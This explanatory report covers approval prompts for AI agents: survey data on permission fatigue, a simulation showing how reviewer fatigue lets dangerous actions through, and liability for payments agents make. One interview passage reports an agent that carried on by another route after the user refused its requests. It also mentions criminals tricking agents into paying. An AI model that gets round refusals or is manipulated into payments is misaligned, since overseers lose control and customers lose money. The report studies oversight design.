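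Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user has seen their combined effect. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less input from users and matched the usual success rate. A shopping agent that fills a basket and asks for approval once at the end works similarly. But actions that can't be undone need approval beforehand. The file system asks before an agent reads a password because a leak can't be reversed, and an instant payment needs the same kind of check.

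Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

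In the survey, 77% said they checked requests to write or delete files, or to gain higher access, more closely than others. If customers also take more care when more money is at stake, a £4,000 payment request might get more attention than a £4 one. However, these are people's own accounts, and someone who approves without thinking may not remember doing so. The researchers also recruited participants partly through professional contacts and social media.

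Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired or in a hurry. A bank shouldn't conclude from 20 quick approvals that a customer wants her agent to pay without asking. They also suggest that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action. A payment screen could display "you can cancel until the shop dispatches this" or "nobody can recall this transfer".

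Refusals can be ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent. The agent stopped asking but carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. A customer who refuses to pay £300 for a hotel might dislike the hotel, think the price is too high or no longer want to travel. An approval screen needs to let her cancel either the one payment or the whole task.

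### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If people get less careful as requests accumulate, asking for more approvals could eventually let through more mistakes. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates this with 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, such as deleting a folder or installing a package. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 so dangerous that a system should block them, and counts the last two groups, 83 actions in total, as dangerous in the results.

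A guard program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching a dangerous action then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

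| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C at 25, reviewing every action lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones, while reviewing 64% of actions lets through about 35. At the lower review rate, the guard approves some dangerous actions itself, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the rest. If the reviewer tired more slowly, the best share of actions to review would be higher.

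The harm comes from reviewing routine actions before dangerous ones. Under the formula, an extra review at the end of the day can't make earlier reviews worse, and it still has a 20% chance of catching a problem. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, reviewing the rest afterwards would never increase the number of dangerous actions let through. A fraud team can reorder its queue this way, but a customer usually can't, because her agent proposes one payment at a time and may need an answer before it can continue.

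The finding that too much review does harm follows from Turan's assumed fatigue curve, which was not fitted to data on real people. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh and never recovers after a break. No human reviewers took part. In a separate test of how much reviewers disagree, three language-model personas labelled the 125 actions, and their agreement was only moderate. One considered 87 actions safe and another only 45.

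Turan also excludes bank fraud cases whose outcomes can eventually be verified, because a bank can then compare the model and the reviewer against actual outcomes and use whichever is better. This comparison is harder for blocked payments, because the bank often never learns whether they were fraudulent. Still, the exclusion is a good reason not to apply these percentages to a fraud team. Approving an agent's purchases is closer to Turan's setting, since whether a hotel is what the customer wanted is partly a matter of opinion. Even for purchases, the simulation supports only a general warning that unnecessary approval requests may leave reviewers with less attention for risky ones.

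### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Suppose the washing machine is too wide for the couple's kitchen. If the woman approved that exact model, AP2's signed approvals and receipts can show what she agreed to buy and at what price. Nobody defrauded her, so the UK's refund rules for authorised push payment fraud presumably don't apply. She would have to rely on the shop's returns policy, a dispute through her card company, or a claim against the agent's provider if the agent had misdescribed the machine. If she had paid by bank transfer, she couldn't use the card network's dispute process.

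If all she had done was set limits in advance, and the agent stayed within them, she would be in much the same position. Her case would be stronger if the agent exceeded them. AP2 requires the shop to check the order against its constraints and the company holding her card details to check the payment, so the signed records should help show which check failed. But they don't settle who pays, because AP2 doesn't cover dispute resolution. Freshfields calls liability for an agent that exceeds a spending limit a central question, and found no guidance on it as of May 2026.

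A criminal might also trick the agent into paying. Freshfields suggests that regulators could treat this like authorised push payment fraud, where the sending and receiving firms split the cost of the customer's refund equally. For a £45,000 payment, each would bear about £22,500. Agents can make many payments quickly, so total losses could be large. Freshfields therefore suggests that banks agree to share losses with the agents' developers. A small developer might be unable to pay its share.

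Under that approach, the customer would not lose her refund just because she approved the payment, since victims of authorised push payment fraud have also consented to the payment. If approval instead moved the loss onto her, banks and merchants would have a reason to ask for it as often as possible, because each approval would give them a record of consent even if she had stopped reading the requests.
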